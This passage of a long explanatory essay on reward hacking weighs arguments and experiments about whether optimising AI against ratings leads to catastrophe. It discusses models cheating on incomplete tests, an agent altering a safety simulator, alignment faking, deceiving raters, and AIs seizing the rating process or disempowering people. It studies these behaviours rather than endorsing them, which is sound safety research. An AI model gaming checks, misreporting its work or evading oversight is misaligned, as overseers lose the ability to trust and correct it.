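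Tyre made a similar point about people. Those who genuinely care about their friends save the effort of constantly calculating their own advantage, and they avoid being caught doing it. Tyre expected these benefits to protect people less from AI systems, which can have much more computing capacity than a brain.

### Could simpler motives survive?

Early in training, a system has no detailed picture of its raters. It learns from scattered examples that particular things are good or bad. Tyre thought that a simple motive such as "don't hurt the humans" would be easy to acquire at that stage. That motive might persist after the system came to understand the rating process.

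A system that already cared about people might even protect that motive. If it realised that training could change it, it would have a reason to give raters whatever they wanted, even when the raters were mistaken, so that training left its motives alone. After deployment it would stop pretending. Tyre admitted that this scenario was bizarre, and said that the system would still hack its ratings, but without hurting anyone.

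Wentworth's answer distinguishes built-in urges from general planning, in which a system uses a model of the world to search for ways of reaching a goal. Human behaviour mixes the two. Wentworth thinks this is because people took over the world as soon as they were intelligent enough to do it, before evolution could refine them further. Developers would probably go on training an AI past the equivalent point, so fewer built-in urges would survive. But Wentworth allows that these urges might remain if an AI became dangerously capable only after deployment, perhaps because someone found a better way to prompt it.

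Tyre was not convinced that general intelligence has to consist mainly of planning. GPT-4 was already fairly general, and Tyre guessed that it worked more like a pile of overlapping rules of thumb. Tyre also mentioned that evolution, a crude training process, gave people a lasting desire for status, which they pursue successfully through careers that no ancestor could have imagined. Tyre acknowledged that this example might be cherry-picked, since evolution mostly failed to make people care about leaving descendants, which is what it selected for.

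### How far should a lesson generalise?

Suppose raters punish an AI for stabbing someone with a pine-handled knife. If it learns only to avoid pine-handled knives, it may try one with a birch handle. Tyre wanted the AI to learn more broadly to respect people's bodies, but not to generalise so far that it treated every example as information about what raters dislike. An AI that generalised that far would avoid stabbing only when stabbing would lower its ratings.

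Safety therefore requires an intermediate degree of generalisation. Tyre eventually accepted, tentatively, that an AI that generalised better would go beyond this range, because the rating process is the true explanation of the examples and intelligent systems are good at finding true explanations. This is the strongest part of Wentworth's case. However, finding the true explanation of one's training is different from adopting it as a goal. A child can discover that their parents used praise to enforce the rule "be kind", and still be kind when the parents aren't looking.

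Better raters would narrow the gap between ratings and true value, which Wentworth's argument depends on. If raters knew everything, the two would never differ in training, so training would not favour pursuing ratings over true value. Wentworth pointed out that training would not rule it out either, so the system might still pursue ratings in situations unlike its training. Tyre also asked about the less ambitious case where raters could see everything the AI knew. Wentworth answered "maybe", because the AI might not think about the consequences people would object to.

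### Do trained systems aim at ratings?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher whose views Wentworth touches on in the dialogue, rejects the inference that a system rewarded for high ratings will want them. In Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever thinking led up to it. A child praised for sharing a toy may come to care about sharing, the other child, or praise, and the reward alone doesn't determine which.

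Turner illustrates the difference with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. One version of the boy cares about working hard. When he notices that his friends' talk of video games will distract him in class, he walks away from them. The other version cares about his mother's judgement of how hard he works, so he has a reason to look for ways to fool her. Turner agrees that a superintelligent version of the second boy would be very dangerous and thinks nobody should try to build one. He disagrees with Wentworth about whether ordinary training produces systems like the second boy by default.

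Yudkowsky doesn't assume that training a system on ratings makes it aim at ratings. Item 16 of *AGI Ruin* states that training a system hard on an exact goal does not give it that goal, and cites evolution's failure to make people care about leaving descendants. Wentworth notes that item 20 is therefore a conditional claim about what would follow if a system did aim hard at ratings. Wentworth thinks a system would do so, while Yudkowsky expects it to acquire some alien goal instead. The conditional claim could be correct even if nobody ever builds a system that aims hard at ratings.

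Turner's argument allows for good outcomes, but it doesn't show that reward will strengthen the right habits. If training doesn't reliably produce either the intended goal or the rewarded one, developers can't predict what it will produce.

*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) records eight team members' reactions to each argument. Items 16 and 18, on mistaken goals and unreliable reward signals, were among those they agreed with most. One member mostly agreed with item 20 but called it misleading, because a major hope is to make the process that oversees a model smarter than the model, so that the model can't easily exploit the overseer's errors. Another was unsure whether people could build enough self-correction into the most important parts of human feedback. The team noted that they often accepted a statement but disagreed about how much danger it implied.

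### Different pictures of the optimiser

Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, suggested in a comment on the dialogue that the two sides are imagining optimisers of very different strengths. He thought Turner's arguments made sense for something like ChatGPT, which learns to imitate human text and then receives ratings for individual actions, but not for a system that worked more like a brain, or one that could discover a lot of new information and use it by itself.

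Byrnes has since developed this distinction in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. The feared system is an agent that learns a model of the world and uses it to plan, rather than a language model. Reinforcement learning shapes both the agent's predictions of reward and its choice of actions. Byrnes thinks that language models may never be able to sustain centuries of open-ended intellectual progress without human help, and that if they could, selection for results would gradually dilute what they had learned from human text.

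In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien*, Byrnes argues that people don't always behave like ruthless planners largely because of "Approval Reward", a part of the brain's reward system that matters for social life, morality and self-image. The dispute is then about whether powerful AIs will have something similar, as Byrnes thinks today's language models do. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes predicts that badly specified rewards will again be a serious problem in the next kind of AI, because programmers will have to write its reward function in code instead of ordinary language.

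If Byrnes is right, Turner's view could be correct about systems under moderate pressure and Yudkowsky's about systems under extreme pressure. Nobody knows how much training on results a language model can undergo before Yudkowsky's view applies to it. Evidence about current chatbots also can't settle the prediction that a different kind of AI will replace language models.

Rohin Shah, who leads safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin in an interview recorded in December 2025 that catastrophic misalignment is plausible, but that he had found no compelling argument that it happens by default. Reinforcement learning tasks at the time lasted a week at most, so his natural prediction was that training would teach models to grab short-term reward rather than form the ambitious long-term goals that would make seizing power worthwhile.

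Wentworth's simulation argument applies even to a system whose goal is limited to its current task, so Shah's point doesn't remove the risk of tampering. A system optimising for a perfect rating this week may still alter the rating software, but it has much less reason to guard that software permanently against all humans. Short training tasks therefore weaken the argument that tampering leads to extinction more than the argument that tampering will happen. This protection would shrink as developers trained on longer tasks.

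Shah also examined reported cases of models lying and scheming and found that most don't resemble a competent AI pursuing an ambitious goal of its own. In a well-known Anthropic experiment, a model tried to preserve its trained values against modification, which Shah says is arguably what it had been trained to do. That result makes Tyre's self-protecting motives look slightly less bizarre, although preserving existing values is safe only if they are good.

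### Must perfect maximisation end badly?

Even a system that does aim at ratings does not necessarily destroy true value. In a comment under the dialogue, Thomas Kwa pointed to the case described earlier, in which the rating is the sum of true value and an independent, light-tailed error.

Another commenter doubted that a rating is true value plus an error. The two might be separate functions that agree on ordinary cases but are almost unrelated elsewhere. One can always define the error as the difference between them, but that error will then depend on true value. Kwa replied that adding an error is natural when a rating leaves out some valuable feature or includes a way to trick the overseer, but conceded that the error's independence from true value was an extremely strong assumption and the biggest weakness of the result.

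Kwa's counterexample shows that imperfect ratings don't necessarily lead to catastrophe. But it has little bearing on a system that can seize control of its raters, because doing so produces an enormous error in the ratings and destroys true value at the same time.

When heavy-tailed rating errors keep selection from improving a chatbot's answers, the chatbot still gives an ordinary answer. But if a machine can reshape the world, an outcome it chooses without regard to what people value could be much worse than if it had done nothing.

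### A theorem about outcome-based objectives

Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy make this comparison precise in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026). They study objectives that score outcomes, which they call consequentialist. A consequentialist objective can reward an AI for curing cancer even if nobody knows how to do it. Other objectives score actions, as when an AI is trained to imitate what people do. The shopping assistant described earlier improved when shoppers rated its advice after seeing the results, but this change moves the objective towards the consequentialist type, which Marklund and colleagues consider more dangerous.

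In their model, the designer fixes an objective in advance. The agent learns how its environment works and then chooses the plan with the highest expected score. True value ranges from −1 to 1, and two baselines help to define catastrophe:

- The *contemporary value* is the best average true value available to an agent that knows nothing about its environment or about what people want. A humanoid robot run by an untrained network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little harm.
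- The *primordial value* is the best average available to an agent that understands its environment perfectly but maximises an objective containing no information about what people want. It might rearrange the whole world to suit an arbitrary score. In the cases the researchers have in mind, this value is close to zero.

Performance is catastrophic if average true value falls below a chosen threshold between these baselines. A catastrophe in this sense is always worse than leaving the machine inert, but it needn't involve any deaths.

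Their practical example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. It is scored on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulated safety tests. Many outages happen because equipment shuts down to protect itself, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger a shutdown. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. Both scores improve while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. A designer could forbid these two tricks after noticing them, but could not list every other trick in advance.

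The theorem gives the least information about people's preferences that an objective must contain to avoid catastrophe. If *t* is the threshold, *b* the baseline (the primordial value plus half its standard deviation) and *a* the attainability, then in bits,

information ≥ (1/a) × [t × log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) × log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))].

Attainability is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The theorem uses the most attainable outcome.

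For an attainability of one in a million, a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, the expression in square brackets is 0.5 × log₂ 50 + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or 2.33 bits. Dividing this by the attainability gives about 2.33 million bits.

A simple case shows where the two factors come from. Imagine a million long lists of possible outcomes. On each list, 1% of the outcomes are safe (worth 1) and the rest are unsafe (worth 0). Only one list will turn out to be achievable, and the designer must write the objective without knowing which. The agent then produces the highest-scoring outcome on that list. For the outcome to be safe half the time, the objective must rank a safe outcome first on half the lists. With no information about what is safe, it would do so on only 1% of them. Raising the share from 1% to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits of information per list, and because the lists have nothing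 in common, the designer needs that much for each of the million.

| Attainability | Threshold | Baseline | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 233 bits |
| 1 in a million | 0.5 | 0.01 | 2.33 million bits (0.29 megabytes) |
| 1 in a million | 0.99 | 0.01 | 6.5 million bits (0.81 megabytes) |
| 1 in a million | 0.5 | 0.000001 | 9.0 million bits (1.1 megabytes) |
| 1 in a billion | 0.5 | 0.01 | 2.33 billion bits (291 megabytes) |

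Whether these amounts are prohibitive depends on how the designer supplies the information. A choice between two options conveys at most one bit, so 2.33 million bits would take at least 2.33 million comparisons, whereas Gao and colleagues used 100,000 to train their reward models. But the same information would fit in a 0.29-megabyte computer file, which is smaller than most photographs. The figures are minimums, and an objective that contains enough information may still be unsafe.

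Marklund and colleagues suggest a far larger figure for the coding agent: specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and a safe objective might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. But their theorem concerns the information needed to find some safe outcome, which is much less than the information needed to describe one fully, unless safe outcomes are extremely rare. With a threshold of 0.5, the expression in square brackets would reach a terabyte only if the baseline were about one in 2 to the power of 16 trillion. A safe objective would therefore be impossibly long only if safe outcomes were that rare or attainability were extremely low, and they measure neither.

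### Are the values of different outcomes independent?

The theorem assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is terrible tells us nothing about any other. But real preferences about similar outcomes are related. If someone objects to being locked in a blue mechanical suit, we can infer without asking that they will object to a green one.

Marklund and colleagues address this with a second theorem, which groups outcomes into cells. Every outcome in a cell has the same value, and different cells remain independent. The formula is the same, except that attainability now means the chance that the agent could reach at least one outcome in a given cell. They argue that this may be no greater than the chance of reaching one particular outcome, in which case generalising within cells does not help. They support this with a case where the agent's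 plans have deterministic results and the outcomes in a cell are either all achievable or all out of reach.

The size of the bound depends heavily on that last condition. Suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is achievable is then 63%, and the minimum information falls from 2.33 million bits to 3.7. Broad categories such as "people remain alive and free to change their minds" presumably contain a huge number of outcomes, some of which could be achievable even if others are not. But a category that broad may include terrible outcomes as well as good ones, and dividing it finely enough to exclude the terrible ones would lower attainability again.

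The theorem also assumes that what people value is unrelated to what the agent can achieve. But designers usually know a lot about both, and can concentrate on the situations their system is likely to meet. The theorem covers only objectives that stay fixed and agents that truly maximise them. The researchers note that developers usually stop training early and then deploy a system that no longer learns. Such a system may not be maximising any outcome-based objective, and the researchers leave open when it would be safe. The theorem therefore doesn't cover Turner's question of whether training on ratings produces a system that pursues ratings.

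Marklund and colleagues prove that a perfect maximiser of a fixed objective can do worse than an inert machine, even when the objective contains a lot of correct information, but they don't prove that the conditions for this hold in any real system. The bound is most worrying for tasks in unfamiliar environments, where designers can't foresee what will be achievable and people's reactions to one outcome are a poor guide to their reactions to another.

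### Goldilocks' law

The same paper proves that an objective with very little information can still be useful if the agent pursues it gently. The agent starts by choosing at random among the best plans available without any information, then shifts towards higher-scoring plans under a KL penalty. A number λ sets the optimisation pressure. For any information limit, however small, some objective within the limit does better than the contemporary value at some level of pressure. Marklund and colleagues call this result Goldilocks' law.

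This holds only if the starting plans have some chance of differing in true value. Suppose a grid operator has two maintenance schedules that look equally good, but one is worth 0.6 and the other 0.4. Choosing at random gives 0.5 on average. A score that picks the better schedule 55% of the time contains less than 0.01 bits of information about which is better, yet following it raises the average to 0.51. If both schedules were worth 0.5, or if the operator had only one, no score could help.

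In the proof, the first small increase in pressure raises true value at a rate equal to the weight of true value in the score times the average variance in true value among the starting plans. Both are positive, so some pressure is better than none. The proof doesn't establish how much pressure is safe or at what pressure true value peaks.

The law also guarantees only that a suitable score exists. The proof constructs one by scaling down the true value and adding independent random noise. An existing rating may instead have systematic errors, as the calculus evaluations did, and then even light optimisation pressure can do harm.

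When the conditions of both results hold, the same weak score improves outcomes under light pressure and causes a catastrophe under full pressure. This supports part of Wentworth's position, because it shows that a rating can work well under light pressure and still lead to disaster at the extreme. However, the comparison is only between light pressure and perfect maximisation, so it does not show how quickly outcomes worsen in between.

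## Deciding whether mild failures give warning of severe ones

Most systems fall somewhere between light pressure and perfect maximisation, and developers usually have to judge the next system by the last one. A company may have optimised its users' ratings for years and fixed the failures it found. Before it trains a more powerful system, it needs to know how far it can rely on that experience.

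### The case for continuity

There are good reasons to rely on mild failures as a warning of severe ones. The raters are still people, so many of their blind spots will recur. Anthropic researchers found in 2023 that raters favour answers that agree with them, and two years later an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made it too agreeable. Harm can also appear early. When Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on simulated approval, harmful replies appeared within a few rounds. And people have repaired failures once they saw them, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the GPT-4o update within days.

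Experience with mild selection is a better guide to the direction of a failure than to its size or timing. In the earlier example, a software fault greatly inflates the rating of one option in 1,000. A manager who chooses the best of four options 100 times has a 67% chance of never encountering the fault. If the manager then starts choosing the best of 1,000, with the same raters and the same fault, a faulty option will win 63% of the time. A failure under mild selection is useful information, but the absence of one is weak evidence that stronger selection is safe.

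### Failures that hide from the people looking for them

Wentworth's essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) challenges the idea that people can fix each failure as it appears. Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and try again. Wentworth thinks humanity will probably survive if this process works for AI, and so worries most about cases where nobody sees what went wrong.

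In one of Wentworth's examples, a software executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers fix some errors, but they also stop the software from reporting others. The dashboard shows fewer errors, but customers have as many problems as before, and later more. Wentworth thinks RLHF works the same way. It corrects the problems that raters notice and favours those they overlook, so the remaining problems are harder to find. This can happen even if the system is neither capable nor deceitful.

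Wentworth considers the objection that large organisations reward employees for hiding problems all the time, yet humanity is still here. Wentworth replies that twentieth-century technology made it hard to wipe out humanity, however badly an organisation failed. This explains why we have survived, but it doesn't show that hidden problems usually stay hidden.

Experiments support part of Wentworth's argument. After Wen and colleagues trained their models, human evaluators approved more wrong answers, and when Williams and colleagues stopped a chatbot from lying about bookings, it began talking users out of booking. But other people may still see the problems that training on ratings hides from the raters. GPT-4o pleased its test users, yet others recognised its flattery within a weekend. Similarly, the executive could telephone some customers. Wentworth's argument is strongest when an organisation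 uses the same ratings to train a system, test it and look for faults.

Some problems escape notice because nobody knows what to look for. Wentworth imagines someone who asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for the garage. The generator works, but the owner never asked whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Asking an AI which questions to ask may not help. If one adviser tells a medieval lord that a strange powder will explode and another says that making it lets people see distant places, the lord has no easy and safe way to find out who is right.

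Wentworth's real-world example is leaded petrol. It made engines run more smoothly, and only a large test lasting decades would have revealed the harm. But countries eventually stopped selling it, so slow damage of this kind can be reversible if people keep the ability to investigate and act.

### Abrupt changes in small simulations

Failures that arrive suddenly leave less time to investigate. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, looked for such failures by training agents of different sizes on the same flawed goals. They wrote nine proxy rewards for simulations of motorway traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies gave a consideration the wrong weight, some replaced it with a different measure, and one measured it in too few places. The proxies were formulas instead of human ratings,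 so the researchers could also calculate the true reward. They increased the number of parameters in the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those five it fell abruptly. In the clearest case, which involved cars joining a motorway, the true goal included short journeys but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge by slowing the other traffic slightly, while larger ones kept their own cars stopped before the junction.

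Stopping can produce a higher average speed than merging. If one car merges and all 21 cars then travel at 90 km/h, the average is 90 km/h. If that car stays stopped and the other 20 travel at 100 km/h, the average rises to about 95 km/h, but the stopped car never reaches its destination.

Checking the proxy against the true reward would not have given reliable warning, because the two were positively correlated in most of the harmful cases. Pan and colleagues also tested detectors that tried to identify failing agents by measuring how far their actions differed from those of a trusted agent. They used 74 agents, 38 of which they had labelled problematic. A detector's score was its chance of ranking a random problematic agent as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. On the COVID task, one detector scored 88% and another 45%, and every detector scored below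 60% on at least one task. As with KL divergence, measuring how far an agent has moved does not show whether the change is harmful.

The study is now mainly of historical interest, since its networks were tiny by current standards. The trusted agent in the motorway case had one hidden layer of four units. Some of the failures are also debatable. In the insulin simulation, larger networks reduced patients' health risk but used more insulin. The study counted this as a failure because the true goal was to minimise cost, but many patients might have preferred the larger network's treatment. Greater capability also does not always make a flawed goal more harmful. In Riverraid, larger networks generally did better on both the proxy and the true reward when the proxy rewarded survival without shooting.

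### How a gradual improvement causes a sudden change

A system's behaviour can change abruptly even when its abilities improve smoothly. In the earlier booking example, training favoured lying once the user caught fewer than 75% of lies. If the assistant slowly becomes a better liar and the share the user catches falls from 95% to 76%, training still favours honesty, but it begins to favour lying when the share reaches 74%.

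A company that only counted lies would see few until shortly before they became common. Testing how convincingly the assistant could lie when asked would give the company earlier warning.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, used a similar idea with language models. They rewarded the models for passing an incomplete set of tests on programming problems, and deliberately left three ways to cheat. One was to return an object that compares as equal to any expected answer. They measured true success with a complete set of tests.

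The main model, which had 14 billion parameters, reached a pass rate of 86% on the incomplete tests. Its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% around step 100 of training, then fell to 12%. By the end, about 65% of its solutions were cheats.

Regular cheating began around step 164. Throughout training, the researchers showed the model fixed example solutions and asked about them. Around step 27, it began to give clear judgements of whether a solution was correct. It began to predict what a limited test would accept around step 47, and to explain how a cheat worked around step 103. A combined score gave about 40 steps' warning of regular cheating.

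This score helped predict cheating even when the model's behaviour still looked good. Versions that cheated less than 5% of the time but had a high score were cheating 37% of the time 20 steps later, while versions that already cheated 15% to 30% of the time but had a low score were cheating only 25% of the time after the same interval. Higher scores also went with more misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming, although both rose during training, so one may not have caused the other.

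The warning depends on knowing which cheats to ask about. Beigi and colleagues showed the model examples of cheats they had planted themselves, but a developer can't give examples of a cheat nobody has thought of. The reward in their experiment also came from an automatic test, and nobody has shown that the same questions would predict when a chatbot will start manipulating human raters.

### Do larger models cross a threshold?

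Beigi and colleagues also compared models of three sizes. The model with 1.5 billion parameters ended up cheating 8% of the time, compared with 48% for the 7-billion model and 65% for the 14-billion model. They describe this pattern as threshold-like, but three sizes are too few to distinguish a sudden jump from a steep slope. Either way, a developer who tested only the smallest model would have badly underestimated the problem.

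*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports no such safe size. In text versions of gridworlds, which are simple simulations for testing AI safety, models earned high visible rewards but did poorly on hidden safety goals, even before any training on the tasks. Training on the visible reward then widened this gap at every size from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Some behaviour that looked safe came from misunderstanding the task. A weak model may therefore have a good record only because it has not worked out how to cheat.

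Wang and colleagues conclude in their review of reward hacking that the risk scales directly with capability. In these experiments, the risk also broadly rose with capability, but not at a consistent rate that would let anyone extrapolate from small models to large ones. The behaviour of small models gave ample warning in the gridworlds but very little in the programming tests.

### Repairs that do not last

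Repairs can be equally misleading. At about step 180, when the main model was cheating 40% of the time, Beigi and colleagues began rewarding one copy for passing the complete tests. Its cheating fell to 6% within 20 steps, and later to 3%, but it could explain the cheats as well as before. When the researchers brought back the incomplete tests, the copy took 22 steps to start cheating regularly again, whereas the model had taken 164 the first time. In other copies, they blocked two of the three ways to cheat, and those copies switched to the third.

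The complete tests stopped nearly all the cheating while they were in use. This repair would fail if a developer took the low rate of cheating as proof that the model was now safe to train on a weaker test.

Cheating can also return when nobody changes the reward. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes small models that solved problems honestly for a while and then relapsed. Given easier problems, Phi-4-mini stayed honest, but Llama-3.2-3B still relapsed. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions could count towards each training update, both models relapsed sooner. A fall in cheating may mean only that honest work currently earns more reward, so a developer needs to test again when the tasks get harder.

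Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, discussed early warnings in a 2023 talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. He thinks that if the danger is real, there is a very good chance of convincing demonstrations in the laboratory first. But a system punished for disabling a server might learn either to stop misbehaving or to misbehave only when nobody will be able to catch and punish it. The small offences would stop in both cases, and Christiano did not know which lesson training would teach.

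If systems learned the second lesson, small failures would become rarer as the danger grew. A system that could not yet take control would behave well because a partial attempt would fail. Christiano called this speculative and gave such outcomes a probability in the tens of per cent. The programming experiments show that a model can keep an ability it has stopped using, but not that it is waiting for a chance to use it.

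### Losing control without a sudden change

Christiano had earlier described a catastrophe that needs no sudden change in any system. Part one of his essay *What failure looks like* (2019), which Wentworth quotes at length, begins by contrasting persuading someone with helping them. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants is harder, because no quick result shows whether the help was good.

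Machine learning is well suited to the first kind of task. Christiano expects people to use it to pursue measurable stand-ins for what they want, such as profit for companies or fewer complaints for the police. In his scenario, this helps at first, but later companies increasingly profit by manipulating customers, and police forces create a false sense of security and suppress complaints.

For a while, people notice the failures and improve the measures. Eventually the systems become too complicated for people to correct unaided, so people give that job to other systems, which are also optimised for something measurable. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People may still be richer than before, but they can no longer change where their society is heading.

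Temporary mistakes would not produce this outcome, so Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, asked what could make the mistakes permanent. Competition might force each company or government to use a system it knows is flawed. People who profit from the systems might block regulation. Others might honestly disagree about whether anything is wrong, since the measured results would be improving. Society might come to depend on the systems, and the systems might resist correction. Rohin Shah, commenting on Clarke's post, thought this dependence and resistance were the main reasons to expect permanence.

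Clarke's historical comparisons include the British colonisation of New Zealand. Each Māori chief needed guns to keep up with rivals, and trade with the British at first made the Māori better off. The British later turned to manipulation, confiscation and war. The case shows how reasonable individual choices can add up to a loss that is hard to reverse. But it also involved a foreign power pursuing its own interests, which the failure in Christiano's part one doesn't require.

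### Would it be worse than today's institutions?

Readers of Christiano's essay pointed out that companies and governments already pursue what is easy to measure. One commenter expected automated systems to be no more powerful or misdirected than modern capitalism. On this view, if a system tried to reduce reported crime by making the report forms longer, people would soon notice and fix the problem, and each scandal would make them more cautious about the next system.

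A longer critique cites George Dantzig, who invented a widely used optimisation method in the 1940s and tried to plan his own diet with it. The computer's first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 stock cubes a day. After several more attempts he settled for an ordinary sensible diet. The critic argued that people usually discover where a new tool fails and stop using it there, with little harm done. The critic also asked why, with so much machine learning already in use, there was no clear sign of the process Christiano described.

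One reply was that Dantzig's computer only made recommendations, whereas a system that acts on its own can do damage before anyone reads its plan. Another was that the argument applies only once AI runs most of the economy, perhaps more than 90% of it. That would explain the lack of clear signs, but it also makes the argument hard to test in advance. Some defenders pointed to social media as an early case, though experiments with feeds have found mixed and mostly small effects on political attitudes.

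Christiano accepted that AI need not favour measurable goals. His concern was with current methods, which try many things and do more of whatever scores well. An AI that could reliably help a person think would weaken his argument.

The critics are right about failures as obvious as the vinegar, but less convincing about failures that leave the measures looking good. Institutions can tolerate a misleading measure for years, as the job site did with its inflated ratings. But the site also kept working, so a persistent failure does not have to become a catastrophe.

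### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason why people might lose the ability to correct their institutions. People influence governments and companies directly through votes and purchases, but these institutions also respond to people because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Wages make up around 60% of US national income, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. Governments funded mainly by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

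If AI took over most of this work, customers could still give one-star ratings and voters could still complain, but institutions would lose less by ignoring them. Inaccurate ratings would still be a problem, and even accurate ones would have less effect.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people remain comfortable but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. If the economy grows twentyfold while the share that people spend falls from 70% to 7%, they can buy twice as much as before but direct only a tenth as large a share of economic activity. A survey of living standards would record an improvement despite this loss of influence.

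Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy institution to correct an unhealthy one can shift the problem elsewhere. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it protects people against the loss of their wages but leaves them dependent on a government that no longer needs their taxes. They suggest tracking AI's share of economic output and of major decisions, and admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

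The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* rates gradual disempowerment as about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It adds that handing decisions to AI could be good if the AI were aligned, because people are often selfish and incompetent. It also raises the question of whether people could respond to the problems as they emerged, which might be impossible with a coup or a sudden takeover.

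Other critics expect trustworthy AI advisers to warn people where a policy leads. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the researchers behind the 2025 paper answered that even perfectly loyal advisers might not solve problems that require cooperation. Several states in an arms race could each have a brilliant AI diplomat and still fail to agree, perhaps because the diplomats found cleverer ways to threaten one another. The researcher was unsure, and thought the main empirical question was whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together.

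Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that holds the process back, such as organised resistance. People also react to what they expect, so a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, and fear of powerful AI could cause major conflict before such AI exists. If Jedlička is right, a smooth, unopposed decline is less likely, but the outcome could still be bad.

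Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but they expect AI-run police to be able to predict and prevent protests. Their disagreement with Jedlička is therefore partly about timing. Resistance could work while institutions still need people's cooperation, but nobody has data on whether it would.

### The four levels compared

Someone who has seen only mild or moderate optimisation can make a reasonable guess about which errors a stronger process will exploit first, but cannot reliably predict when a new strategy will appear, how much harm it will do, or whether an earlier fix will keep working. The table compares single processes at each level, but a gradual loss of control could come from many systems at the first three levels, even if none of them reached the fourth.

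| Level | Typical failure | Who can notice it | How soon | Can people undo it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Ratings miss delayed or invisible effects | Anyone who compares ratings with later results | Often months or years | Usually, though some people have already lost out | Field data, some with random assignment |
| Moderate | Flattery and a confident manner | Onlookers and independent testers, often before users | Days if it is blatant, much longer in private advice | Developers can restore an older model, but users may have acted on its advice | A major public incident and experiments with people |
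| Strong | Hidden errors, lies and manipulation of selected users | Testers who know the right answer or can inspect the work, seldom the rater | Within a few training rounds if someone tests for it, otherwise perhaps only after harm | Partly, since retraining may stop the behaviour but leave the ability | Laboratory experiments, mostly with simulated raters or automatic scores |
| Extreme (argument only) | Takeover of the rating process | Possibly nobody in time | Possibly without warning | Probably not | No observed case, only arguments and theorems about simplified models |

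## Choosing a way to limit the optimisation

Mild failures give little warning of when a severe one will start, so a developer has to decide beforehand how to limit the optimisation. The main options are to stop early, penalise large changes, pick at random among good options, or mark down scores that may be unreliable. A developer can also improve the rating itself, which leaves fewer errors to exploit.

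### Stopping early

Early stopping needs a second measure of true value, which can be one that is too slow or expensive to train on, such as specialists' judgements of a few hundred answers. The developer trains on the rating, applies the second measure at intervals, and keeps the version that scored best on it. This requires no theory about the rating's errors. Stopping slightly too soon loses little true value if the curve is flat near its peak, as it was in the best-of-n experiments.

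In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that ends a training run when the costlier measure falls twice in a row. They simulated a computing service with 200 training jobs, most of them RLHF. In 60% of the RLHF runs, quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then declined. In the rest, it kept rising.

| Rule for stopping a run | Declining runs it stopped | Healthy runs it stopped |
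|---|---|---|
| Two falls in a row on the costlier measure | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| A fixed point, at 50% or 65% of the run | 100% | 64.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |

Checking every 5% of a run saved 24% of the planned computing, but the saving fell below 1% with checks every 30%. At that interval, a run that peaks at 65% is nearly over before the measure can fall twice.

In the simulation, the costlier measure was true quality plus some noise, so the test could not show what happens when that measure shares the rating's mistakes. Specialists who are also impressed by a confident tone would let a run continue for too long. Noise could also make the rule end a run on a temporary plateau. If true value is not changing, any three noisy measurements have a one-in-six chance of falling twice in a row, and a series of six has about an even chance of containing such a fall.

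Using the costlier measure to choose the best of twenty saved versions is also a form of best-of-20 selection, so part of the winner's lead is luck. Wahi recommends a final set of test cases not used in earlier decisions. Early stopping suits models better than institutions because a developer can restore last month's model, while a hospital that has been rewarding popular doctors can't undo the departure of those who left during that time.

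### Tuning best-of-n

With best-of-n, stopping early means choosing n. HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, takes a sample of answers with both ratings and true scores and calculates the n at which more selection stops helping. The developer needs to do this only once, and a slower, more expensive model can supply the true scores.

The method can also tune the earlier, softer rule, in which each candidate's chance of being picked is proportional to e^(λ × rating). At λ = 0 the rating has no effect, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. One test used 60,000 answers, with ratings altered to run opposite to the true score among the top few per cent. When this affected 5% of answers, from about n = 50 the tuned rule achieved about 10% more true value than ordinary best-of-n, which at that point picks one of the misleading answers 92% of the time.

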